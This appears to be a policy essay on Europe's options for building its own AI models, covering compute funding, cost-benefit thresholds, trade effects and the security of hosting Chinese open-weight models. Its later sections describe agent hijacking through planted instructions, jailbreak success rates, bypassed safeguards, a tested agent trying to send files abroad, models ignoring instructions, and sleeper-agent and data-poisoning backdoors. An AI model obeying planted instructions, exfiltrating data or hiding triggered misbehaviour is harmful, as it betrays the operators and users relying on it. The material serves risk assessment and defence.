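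Until those sites open, public projects rely on the EU's supercomputers, which had a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Bruegel pointed out that the chips in Meta's largest data centre cost more than twice that. The EU designed the supercomputers for science, and each has at most a few thousand processors suited to AI.

TildeOpen shows what a small team can get from them. In a 2024 EU competition, Tilde won its 2 million processor-hours on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI and a prize of €250,000. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million processor-hours, only 40% more, and produced a far larger and stronger model. Part of the difference is that LUMI's processors are older and slower than DeepSeek's. The rest probably comes from DeepSeek's experience and the many experiments it did before that run. The European Commission presents TildeOpen as a success of its computing programme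 but gives no test scores or number of users.

Germany's SOOFI aimed higher. Deutsche Telekom spoke of a model with 100 billion parameters when the project began, but Soofi S has 30 billion.

OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began in February 2025 to build open models for all the EU's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, about €20 million of it from the EU, and it also gets supercomputer time. Mistral's latest funding round was 80 times as large. National projects had clearer plans for how their models would be used. Euronews reported in December 2025 that Spain wanted to turn its Alia models into a chatbot for the tax agency, and that Portugal planned to use Amalia on its public services website.

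| Programme | Compute | Model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TildeOpen (Latvia) | 2 million processor-hours on LUMI | 30 billion parameters | Released in September 2025 |
| SOOFI (Germany) | Up to 1,024 processors | 30 billion parameters; the goal was 100 billion | Weights public, trials with industry |
| OpenEuroLLM | EU supercomputers | Open models for the official EU languages | No model on the scale of Large 4 |
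| Domyn's consortium, winner of the EU's call for a frontier model | Public support from the EU | At least 400 billion parameters planned | Chosen in June 2026 |
| AI gigafactories | More than 100,000 processors each | None of their own | Call for bids opened in July 2026 |

None of these programmes has yet shown that it can produce a general-purpose model that people would choose over the free ones, and none has had the means to. Europe has divided its money among many projects. Kostanic counted 35 national language models. If each had used as much compute as TildeOpen, together they would have used 70 million processor-hours, 25 times as many as V3's final run. That would have been enough for one large model and many experiments, but the countries would have objected to pooling it all, since each wanted a model that is good in its own language.

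A gigafactory with 100,000 processors could deliver TildeOpen's 2 million processor-hours in 20 hours. A public team that got a tenth of one site all year would have 10,000 processors, more than twice as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. Renting them at $2 to $3 per processor-hour would cost $175 million to $260 million a year. Including data, 400 staff and other costs, such a team might spend something like €500 million a year, close to what Z.ai and MiniMax spent in 2025.

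### How likely a cut-off has to be

A European laboratory is partly an insurance policy, and like any other it can be too expensive. If it costs *C* a year and would avert a loss of *A* in a cut-off, it pays for itself when the yearly probability of a cut-off is at least

*p* = *C* ÷ *A*.

The averted loss is easy to overstate, because a European model averts nothing until it is better than the best foreign weights that Europeans have already downloaded. If the cut-off lasts *D* months, the European model needs *G* months to overtake those weights, and it then saves *v* a month,

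*A* = *v* · max(*D* − *G*, 0).

The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose that 20 million Europeans use these models at work, and that each gains €50 a month from having a current model instead of an ageing one. Then *v* is €1 billion a month. Suppose also that everyone has a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about one month behind the frontier when the supply stops.

The table compares three laboratories. The first is the public team just described, which might run 17 months behind the frontier. The second spends €3 billion a year and stays about 11 months behind, like Mistral now. The third has the resources of a leading Chinese laboratory, spends €9 billion a year and stays four months behind. Each entry is the minimum yearly probability of a cut-off at which the laboratory is worth its cost.

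| Laboratory | Months to overtake the copy of Kimi | Cut-off of one year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.5 billion a year | 16 | never pays | 6% | 2.5% |
| €3 billion a year | 10 | never pays | 21% | 12% |
| €9 billion a year | 3 | 100% | 43% | 27% |

An interruption as short as the one in June 2026 would not justify building any of the laboratories. If cut-offs last two years, the €3 billion laboratory pays for itself only if they happen at least about every five years, and the cheapest does if they happen at least every sixteen. The expensive laboratory helps sooner, but at this value of *v* the extra months are not worth the extra billions. It would be the best choice only if a current model were worth much more than €50 a month to each user, as it might be if AI systems did much of the work themselves.

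These thresholds are high compared with the likely danger. In the illustration in the section on withdrawal, the chance of losing both Chinese and American open weights within a few years was about 2%. If that means four years, it is about 0.5% a year, far below even the cheapest laboratory's threshold. For users who accept only American models, the chance was 18%, or about 5% a year, which is enough to justify the cheapest laboratory if the cut-off lasts three years. But those users are only part of the 20 million. If they were a third, *v* would be a third as large and the threshold would triple to 7.5%. However, their fallback, Amazon's Ergo, is weaker than Kimi, so a European model would overtake it sooner.

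If a European team kept improving the downloaded weights and recovered a third of each month's progress, as in the earlier example, a laboratory would need 15 months instead of 10 to overtake Kimi. The threshold for the €3 billion laboratory in a two-year cut-off would rise from 21% to 33%. Each kind of insurance is therefore worth less to a country that already has the other.

Building is easier for a government to justify if others pay part of the cost. Mistral's customers and investors bear most of its costs, so for a government *C* is only what the government adds. If €0.5 billion a year of public money kept Mistral training large models when it would otherwise stop, the threshold for a two-year cut-off would fall from 21% to about 4%. If Mistral would carry on anyway, the money would buy hardly any insurance. So it matters whether Mistral's private investors would stay for long if its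 models remained a year behind.

Building a laboratory also brings yearly benefits whether or not a cut-off happens, such as trained engineers and officials who can judge a foreign model. A government can subtract the value of these benefits from the cost before calculating the threshold. If they were worth €300 million a year, the threshold for the cheapest laboratory in a two-year cut-off would fall from 6% to 2.5%. For the €9 billion laboratory, even €1 billion of such benefits would lower it only from 43% to 38%.

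## Who earns the money when models are foreign

Arthur Mensch says European companies pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and he expects the same to happen with AI. On 20 October he warned that apps built on American or Chinese models would give Europe a "big trade balance problem", Constantin reported. Whether he is right depends on what the €260 billion measures and on whether a company that uses a foreign model has to pay its developer.

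### Where the €260 billion comes from

The figure comes from *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study by the French economics consultancy Asterès for Cigref, an association of large French organisations that buy IT. Asterès could not use trade statistics, because American companies book much of their European business in Ireland for tax reasons. In those statistics, the EU exported $413 billion of computer services in 2022 and the United States $47 billion. Asterès instead interviewed the IT chiefs of six large French companies and built its estimate from their answers.

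1. Large companies spend about 2.2% of their revenue on cloud services and software. Asterès assumed half that share for small ones, which gave €66 billion for France.
2. France accounts for about 16% of the EU economy, so the EU total is about €400 billion.
3. American providers receive 83% of that, or about €330 billion.
4. They create about 80% of the value of those sales in the United States, which comes to €264 billion.

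Asterès considers the 80% the least certain step. The total is also uncertain, as other estimates of the European cloud and software market range from €300 billion to €550 billion. The same percentages would then give between about €200 billion and €365 billion. Henri d'Agrain, who heads Cigref, told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that Eurostat, the European Central Bank and the IMF had no figures of their own (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026)).

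The estimate covers companies, not households or governments, and leaves out hardware. Mensch's wording is cautious if anything, because the estimate has companies paying American providers €330 billion. But almost none of that money is spent on AI models. Rhodium puts the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion. If a quarter of it came from the EU, which is a guess, Europeans would be paying the two companies about €23 billion a year, less than a tenth of Mensch's figure.

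Prices are better evidence for his view than the total. CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) reports a follow-up survey of 54 IT chiefs, in which cloud and software costs rose 8.7% a year over three years, and by as much as 51% when a contract came up for renewal. D'Agrain thinks 2.7% would be normal, and blames the difficulty of leaving a supplier once a company has built its systems around it. Cigref represents the buyers, who want lower prices, but a 51% increase is hard to explain without some lock-in.

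Part of the increase is for AI that providers bundle into software their customers already use. ActuIA's *Cigref* (2026) reports that half of the IT chiefs could not measure its benefits. A company that downloads Kimi still pays for the bundle because it is buying the office software, and a European frontier model would not change that.

### Salaries or model fees

Jarek Kutylowski of DeepL told Politico that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers, and that without European models this money goes to the United States. An engineer in Munich pays taxes and rent in Germany out of her salary, while most of a fee to Anthropic leaves the country.

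Suppose an engineer who cost €80,000 a year leaves, and the company spends €20,000 more a year on a closed foreign model instead of hiring a replacement. The €20,000 goes abroad, and the company has €60,000 left for its owners, its other staff or lower prices. Whether Europe is poorer depends mostly on how soon the engineer finds other useful work. A European model would keep some of the €20,000 in Europe, but the company would still have cut the job.

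### What European companies gain from using AI

The opposing view is that users get most of the benefit of a technology, whoever sells it. Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm (2026), in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, point out that Google earned a lot of money over twenty years while Europeans benefited from its search engine, maps and email. They add that Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing, while Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports.

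European companies can only benefit in this way if they use AI, and in 2025 most did not. Among EU companies with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, the latest EU-wide figure, according to the European Data Portal. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania (The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). It was 55% among large companies and about 19% among small and medium-sized ones.

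Those figures are probably well out of date. In Finland, 55% of companies used AI in spring 2026, 17 percentage points more than a year earlier (Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026)). In a separate EU survey this autumn, 42% of small and medium-sized companies reported using AI or automated management tools, though most of those users described their use as limited and experimental (The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026)).

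The best evidence on productivity comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 12,000 companies in the EU and the United States. Well-run companies are both more productive and quicker to try new tools, so simply comparing AI users with non-users would mislead. The paper instead predicts adoption at European companies from how widely comparable American companies had adopted AI. A European company's management cannot influence what its American peers do, so this method gives an estimate of AI's effect that is less distorted by differences in management. The estimate could still be too high if some industries were thriving on both continents for other reasons.

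Aldasoro and colleagues found that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4%. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large companies, and also depended on spending on software, data and training. They saw no sign that companies were replacing workers in the short run, which is somewhat reassuring about Kutylowski's engineers, although the study's data predate this year's coding agents. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the European chambers of commerce, also links adoption to higher productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Her method shows a correlation but does not establish causation.

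Asterès puts the €264 billion at about 1.5% of EU output, so total output is about €17.6 trillion. If companies that produce a fifth of that become 4% more productive, they gain about €140 billion a year, or six times the guess of €23 billion for model fees. Raising adoption everywhere to Denmark's level would add another €155 billion. These estimates are slightly too high, because small companies gain less and every adopter has other costs. They also include older kinds of AI that don't use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Still, the benefits of wider use look much larger than the fees Europe could keep by owning the models.

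### Renting a closed model and hosting an open one

Developers of American and Chinese models don't earn money from users in the same way, although Mensch and Kutylowski both speak of the models together. A company that rents Claude pays Anthropic for every request, while one that downloads DeepSeek's weights pays DeepSeek nothing and spends its money on processors, electricity and staff. Some licences require large companies that sell access to a model to pay a fee, but ordinary users of the weights don't owe one.

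This spring, a million output tokens cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, according to Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture*. A company of 1,000 people whose staff and software agents generate 80,000 output tokens per person per working day would use 20 billion a year. To host a large open-weight model, it would rent a server with eight processors around the clock at $3 per processor-hour, or $210,000 a year, and pay an engineer $170,000 a year to look after it.

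| Arrangement | Yearly bill | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, rented | $500,000 | The American developer |
| Open-weight model, rented from a European host that matches MiniMax's price | $23,000 | The host, which pays for processors and power |
| Open-weight model, self-hosted on a rented European server | $380,000 | $210,000 to the data centre, $170,000 to the engineer |

The closed model's bill would be higher in practice, because providers also charge for the text a model reads. But the comparison favors the open-weight option, because MiniMax M2.5 was the weaker model. If a stronger open-weight model cost $5 per million tokens, the company would still pay a host only $100,000.

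Self-hosting is more sensitive to the assumptions. It becomes cheaper than the closed model, which charges $25 per million tokens, above about 15 billion tokens a year. The $3 rent is at the top of the range that analysts use for an older Nvidia processor, and newer ones cost more. If the rent doubled, the threshold would rise to about 24 billion tokens, and it would be cheaper for this company to stay with Claude. Self-hosting would be cheaper than a host that charges $1.15 only above 330 billion tokens a year, more than one server could plausibly produce. Companies that self-host are mostly paying for privacy and control.

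A European company that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own processors still sends some money abroad. Eight processors at $30,000 each, used for four years, cost $60,000 a year, which goes to Nvidia. A European model would run on the same processors, so the company would send the same amount abroad.

If the company rents its server from Amazon or Microsoft, much more of the $210,000 goes to the United States. Who owns the data centre therefore matters more to Europe's trade balance than which country the model comes from. D'Agrain told the inquiry that infrastructure makes up 80% of the full cost of AI and model development only 20%. He considers it an illusion that Europe can give up on the cloud and concentrate on AI.

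Mensch disagrees. He regards traditional hosting as a low-margin commodity and thinks the value now lies in models, according to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. Both men may be right, since a business can take in most of the spending and still earn little profit.

### Are the models themselves profitable?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Mensch has picked the wrong part of the AI industry. They say model developers are squeezed between customers who can switch by changing a setting and suppliers with enormous market power. Facebook keeps its users because their friends are there, but nothing similar ties a company to a language model. Open-weight models also limit how much a closed one can charge, and developers must spend what they earn on the next, more expensive training run. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the precedent of EMI, the British company that invented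 the CT scanner in the early 1970s, put its revenue into staying ahead and needed a rescue by 1980.

They argue that profits collect upstream and downstream of the model developers. Upstream are Nvidia, memory chip makers and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The newsletter SemiAnalysis projects that AI processors will take up 60% of TSMC's output on one advanced production process this year, compared with 9% last year. Downstream are the organisations that reorganise their work around AI. A tax office, for instance, can already use AI to spot suspicious returns, but it has to justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model would speed up that work only a little.

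The accounts of American AI companies partly support the argument that model developers will struggle to make a profit. This spring Anthropic told investors to expect its first operating profit, about $559 million for the second quarter, but it lost $567 million in the third. Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to *Europe's AI Trap* (Stevens, 2026). But customers have not treated models as interchangeable. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while much cheaper open-weight models were available.

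Pieter Garicano and Grimm argue that people will pay heavily for the best model because a slightly better result can bring a much larger reward in business competition, in court and in financial markets. In their view, "the second mover earns nothing", and they note that the revenue Mistral reported earlier this year was less than 1% of Anthropic's.

Both theories are discouraging for a European developer that hopes to make money, because either models are interchangeable and nobody earns much from them, or they aren't and the leaders earn nearly everything. Saa-Requejo and Luis Garicano want a group of countries to fund a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier, but they want it to keep prices down for users. A commenter on Silicon Continent, the newsletter that published the essay, objected that a government-funded competitor would be more likely to hurt Mistral than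 to affect the wider market.

### When the developer becomes a competitor

Model developers can escape the squeeze by selling finished products, as Anthropic does with its programming tool Claude Code. That worries companies that build on their models. Suppose a legal-software firm charges €200 a month per lawyer and pays a developer €100 of that for the model, which costs the developer €40 to run. The developer could launch its own legal assistant at €150 and earn €110 per lawyer after running costs. If the software firm matched that price, it would have €50 left after paying for the model to cover all its other costs.

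The firm is best protected if it can switch to another model. If an open-weight model did the work for €30, the firm could charge €150 and keep €120. Switching helps less when clients insist on the latest model. Max Junestrand of Legora conceded that getting new models later than American competitors is "of course" a disadvantage, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

The danger also depends on who holds the data. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect manufacturers to stay fairly safe as long as their machine data remain on their own servers, but they think coding may be an exception because a model developer might learn from its users and pull ahead. Kutylowski's example is also software engineering, so his warning fits his own industry better than most others.

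In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) expects whoever controls the models and the cloud to take the profit from Europe's factories. But much of her remedy is European computing capacity, and manufacturers could use that to run Chinese or American open-weight models.

### How much a European model could keep at home

Keeping the money in Europe is a poor reason to build a model for work that open weights do well. The company in the example would pay a European host $23,000 to run an open-weight model, so a European model could save it at most that much, and Nvidia would be paid in either case.

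The reason is stronger for work that companies now give to closed models, because the same company sends $500,000 a year to the United States. But a European developer would have to win that customer from Anthropic. Customers who can use a weaker model can already switch to a cheaper one, and those who keep paying $25 mostly want the best model available. Europe would therefore have to match the best models to recover the largest fees.

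A European developer that won a tenth of the estimated €23 billion would take in €2.3 billion a year, less than Mistral raised in September. It would spend much of that on American processors, since compute made up 70% of Anthropic's costs in 2025. If fees for closed models grew as large as today's €264 billion cloud and software bill, a tenth would be €26 billion a year. Anthropic's growth makes that conceivable, but open-weight models would also have to fail to hold prices down.

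## Security risks of running Chinese models on European servers

A European host can sell access to a Chinese open-weight model for a small fraction of Claude's price, and the model's developer never sees the customer's requests. Critics such as Küsters still want European companies to avoid these models because they worry about data going to China, answers that favour the Chinese government, weak resistance to attackers, and backdoors. Self-hosting nearly eliminates the data risk but does much less to reduce the other three.

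### Data sent to China

European regulators have acted against DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to the company, but not against DeepSeek's weights. According to JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek's privacy policy says that the company stores and processes personal data in China, though a supplement offers extra safeguards to European users. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to cooperate with the government. Nobody has documented the government forcing a company to hand over user data, but it has the legal power to do so.

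Italy's data protection authority banned the DeepSeek app on 30 January 2025, the first Western authority to do so, after the company gave inadequate answers to its questions (*DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026)). On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers (The Decoder, *Deepseek faces possible removal from german app stores*). DeepSeek did none of these, and in late June the commissioner declared the transfers unlawful and reported the app to Apple and Google (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). She argued that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies and that users have no enforceable rights in China.

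These measures had little effect on DeepSeek's growth. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* reports that downloads rose 960% at the height of the regulatory pressure, although the app is strongest in China and in countries under Western sanctions. IAPP also questions whether "transfer" is the right legal term when users give their data directly to a Chinese company. The courts have also not settled how far regulators can go. According to Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026), Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok in June but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending the company's data transfers to China.

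None of this applies to a downloaded model. A program on the user's own server turns a question into numbers, combines them with the weights and produces text, all without contacting the developer. The operator can check this by disconnecting the server from the internet and seeing that the model still answers. CAISI, the US government's testing body, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, without using Z.ai's online service.

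Some model downloads contain program files as well as weights, and a program can do anything the server allows, so a careful operator loads only the weights and uses serving software from a source it trusts. A company that buys access to a model through a marketplace also has to check where the host is, because one of the hosts may be the Chinese developer.

The last exception is an agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. A plain chatbot can only return text to its user, but an agent can send files abroad if its operator gives it the tools and leaves the connection open. The Qwen model in Cohere's test tried to do this. A firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses would stop such an attempt, whatever the reason for it.

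### Political slant

China has regulated the output of generative AI since August 2023. The rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering such a service to the public, and officials check how their models handle political questions.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan 60%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek also missed the key facts completely in about 22% of its answers, compared with 6% to 10% for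 the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu tested two other possible explanations for the refusals: that Chinese models are worse in general, and that their training text contains less about these events. On 30 less sensitive topics, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, which would be odd if the Chinese models were generally weaker. All the models refused less often in English, but a model's country of origin made more difference than the language of the question. Pan and Xu stress that this does not prove the rules caused the refusals.

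They queried the models through programming interfaces, so filters on a developer's service may explain part of what they saw. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, sent 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight systems and measured how far each system's answers departed from the rest. The systems included DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service and on Amazon's cloud. The version on DeepSeek's service stood out clearly, but the Amazon version did not. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about American politics.

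That is good news for self-hosting, but CAISI found some slant in the weights themselves. It ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines and counted how often they agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party claims. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the results for V3.1, and CAISI later ran a similar test with more questions on Kimi K2 Thinking. A slant of a few per cent could easily be too small for Arbabi and Kerschbaum's comparison to detect.

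*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the comparison with ChatGPT that Küsters cites. The researchers turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions without names or dates, put them to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in three written forms, and had another model mark the answers for propaganda. A human checked a sample of the marks on R1's answers and agreed with 93%.

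| Model and what the test counted | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, answers that agree with misleading party claims (TechRepublic) | 12% | 5% |
| American models, same test | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, party talking points the model agrees with (CAISI) | 26% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, answers marked as propaganda (Huang and colleagues) | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| o3-mini-high, same test | 4.8% | 0.2% |

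The percentages are comparable only within a test, but in every test the Chinese models did worse in Chinese than in English. In English, Huang and colleagues' marker flagged one R1 answer out of 1,200 and two from the OpenAI model. Hostility to the United States appeared in 5% of R1's Simplified Chinese answers and in none of the OpenAI model's answers in any language.

Küsters emphasizes the propaganda in R1's answers about lifestyle and culture. In Simplified Chinese, propaganda appeared in about 12 of R1's culture answers and 8 of the OpenAI model's, and in 3 of R1's lifestyle answers and none of the OpenAI model's. These numbers are too small to support a claim of systematic distortion in everyday topics. Huang and colleagues also work at Taiwanese institutions, including the National Defense University, which have reasons to look hard for Chinese propaganda.

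The other study Küsters relies on, which he calls a *Nature* study, seems to be a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports* on bilingual OpenAI models that answer differently about China in Chinese and in English. The paper is evidence that text from a censored internet can influence any model that learns Chinese, wherever its developer is based. Küsters also writes that DeepSeek censors sensitive topics in 85% of cases. Pan and Xu's figure for refusals was less than half that. The difference probably depends on how provocative the questions are and on what counts as censorship.

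American models also have slants. In Arbabi and Kerschbaum's test, Meta's chatbot gave unusual answers to questions about Meta, but the downloadable Llama 4 did not. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found marked differences among American models, with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok furthest apart.

The Chinese slant matters more for some uses than others. An insurer sorting claims is unlikely to come across it, but a foreign ministry that asks for a briefing on Taiwan might, and so might a school publisher. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking almost uncensored in Spanish and Arabic, which is encouraging for other European languages, though none of these tests covered German, French or Polish. Europeans who work in Chinese have more reason for caution. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that DeepSeek's moral judgements differed most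 from those of four Western models on Mandarin questions about corruption or government.

Fine-tuning can reduce the slant. Columbro (2025), in *Open Source AI*, notes that developers uncensored DeepSeek's open models within weeks, as Perplexity did with R1, and published the results and instructions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's last experiment suggests why this is fairly easy. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's service and from Claude. The model shifted further when the mixture contained more DeepSeek answers, and the shift was measurable after a single pass through the data. If a little training can introduce the slant, it should also be able to remove much of it, though perhaps not all.

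### Jailbreaks, hijacked agents and flawed code

Users jailbreak models themselves, but agent hijacking is an attack by a third party, who hides instructions in an email, web page or code repository that the agent will read, as CAISI explains. Hijacking is the bigger concern for a company that runs a model for its own staff, because the company is the victim.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

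CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". The department was also considering a trade blacklist for Chinese laboratories that year, so it had reasons to publish bad news about DeepSeek. The American comparison models included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, so the comparison was not simply between open-weight and closed models. But CAISI's summary gives only an average for the American models, not a separate result for gpt-oss.

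CAISI's later work makes outright bias less likely, because it reported progress by a Chinese competitor. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the best of 31 published attacks for each situation. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Developers can train a model to resist published attacks, so CAISI also used software that kept generating new ones. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones.

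GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. The American models were tested with their owners' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a customer's server. A European operator could add such filters itself.

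A second government saw the same weakness in July, when UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks on other computers.

Z.ai then tried to be more careful with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of its weights to strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. One expert they quoted knew of no earlier Chinese release that a laboratory had delayed for safety reasons. Anthropic's researchers still got past the safeguards easily, as Fasano and colleagues reported in September. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers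 say* (2026)).

These results are alarming for society but are weaker evidence of danger to a company that hosts the model. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security and notes that its developers release it with open weights. Criminals can use those weights whether or not a hospital in Ghent does, so the hospital would not reduce that risk by choosing a different model.

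In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions. An agent that does this can harm its operator even without an attacker, for example by deleting the wrong files or contacting the wrong people.

A weak model can also harm a company through the code it writes. In one of CAISI's secret tests, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Programmers usually notice code that doesn't work, but they may miss working code that leaves a hole for attackers. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the request was neutral, and in 27% when it mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's service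 could not have caused the increase. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from attention, but other researchers can repeat the test on the same weights.

### Backdoors

Küsters fears backdoors that stay hidden until a particular signal arrives, and research has shown that these are possible. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models they had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code until its instructions mentioned a certain year, then inserted security flaws. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

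Outsiders may be able to plant backdoors too. In October 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, and that this number hardly changed across models of very different sizes. Gibberish is harmless, and more damaging behaviour may be harder to plant.

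Detection has also improved. Anthropic's researchers found that fairly simple measurements of internal activity could reveal when models they had deliberately trained to misbehave were about to do so. This was easier than searching a model trained by someone else, because they knew what they were looking for. Holding a model's weights at least makes such measurements possible, which renting a closed model does not.

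No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. Küsters names no case, and CAISI's security tests of GLM-5.2 were not designed to look for one. The closest evidence is CrowdStrike's finding that a politically loaded word made R1's code worse, but CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of political training than deliberate. An increase in flawed code from 19% to 27% would also be of little use to an attacker, since most of the code would have no extra flaw and the rest would look like it contained ordinary mistakes.

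The lack of a known backdoor is weak reassurance, because a good one would be hard to find. Chinese companies' incentives are somewhat more reassuring. Published weights stay available forever, and researchers in every country can search them with better tools each year. If anyone found a deliberate backdoor in Kimi, foreign customers would probably abandon all Chinese models, and Chinese companies would lose the users they release their weights to attract. A government preparing for war might accept that loss. It would also have to get a signal to the model to activate the backdoor, and on an isolated network, the model receives information about a crisis only through what its users enter.

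### What the operator can do

Testing works well against common faults and badly against rare triggers. If a share *f* of the test questions contains the trigger, the chance that *N* questions all miss it is

(1 − *f*)^*N*.

If a trigger occurs in a fraction *f* of questions, a tester needs about 3 ÷ *f* questions for a 95% chance of setting it off at least once. For a word that occurs in one question in a million, that means three million questions. The answers would cost only about $3,500, assuming 1,000 tokens each and a host that might charge $1.15 per million tokens. But a competent saboteur would choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary text, so ordinary questions would not set it off. The tester must also recognise a bad answer, which is harder when it is a program with a subtle flaw than when it is gibberish.

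Isolation protects data reliably and has little downside for work such as summarising files. It does not prevent harm from slanted answers or flawed code, because that harm occurs when people read the answers or run the code. Fine-tuning can reduce the slant and adapt the model to its task, but the Anthropic experiment suggests it is unlikely to remove a well-hidden backdoor. Careless fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

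The strongest protection is to limit what the model can access and do. Suppose attackers send a company 1,000 emails a year containing malicious instructions, and a good American model follows 0.5% of them, resulting in five hijackings. A model 12 times as vulnerable, as DeepSeek's was in 2025, would be hijacked 60 times. If the agent can read the inbox and also send messages outside the company, even five hijackings could be disastrous. If it can only draft replies that an employee has to approve, most of the 60 would do no harm. For an operator who sets permissions well, the choice of model matters much less than CAISI's figures suggest.

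Before running any code the model writes, the operator can check all of it with the usual security scanners and a second model from a different developer. The second model is unlikely to have learned to overlook a flaw that the first developer planted. This works less well if one model was trained on the other's outputs.

All these limits make agents less useful, because an agent that needs approval to send email or change a setting saves less time, and the most valuable agents have wide permissions. So a company that can trust a model's developer can give the model wider permissions and get more out of it.

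### What a European model would change

If a company already hosts its own model, switching to a European one does not make its data any safer. For a company that rents access, data is much safer with a European provider, but that provider can run Chinese weights.

A European-built model would avoid the direct influence of China's content rules, but not every trace of them. Pan and Xu cite research showing that Chinese government positions appear in widely used training text. Even OpenAI's o3-mini-high produced propaganda in nearly 5% of its Simplified Chinese answers. A European model trained on DeepSeek's answers would pick up more, as the small Llama model did. Mistral's customers cannot rule this out without seeing its training data, whereas users of Soofi S can check its list of sources.

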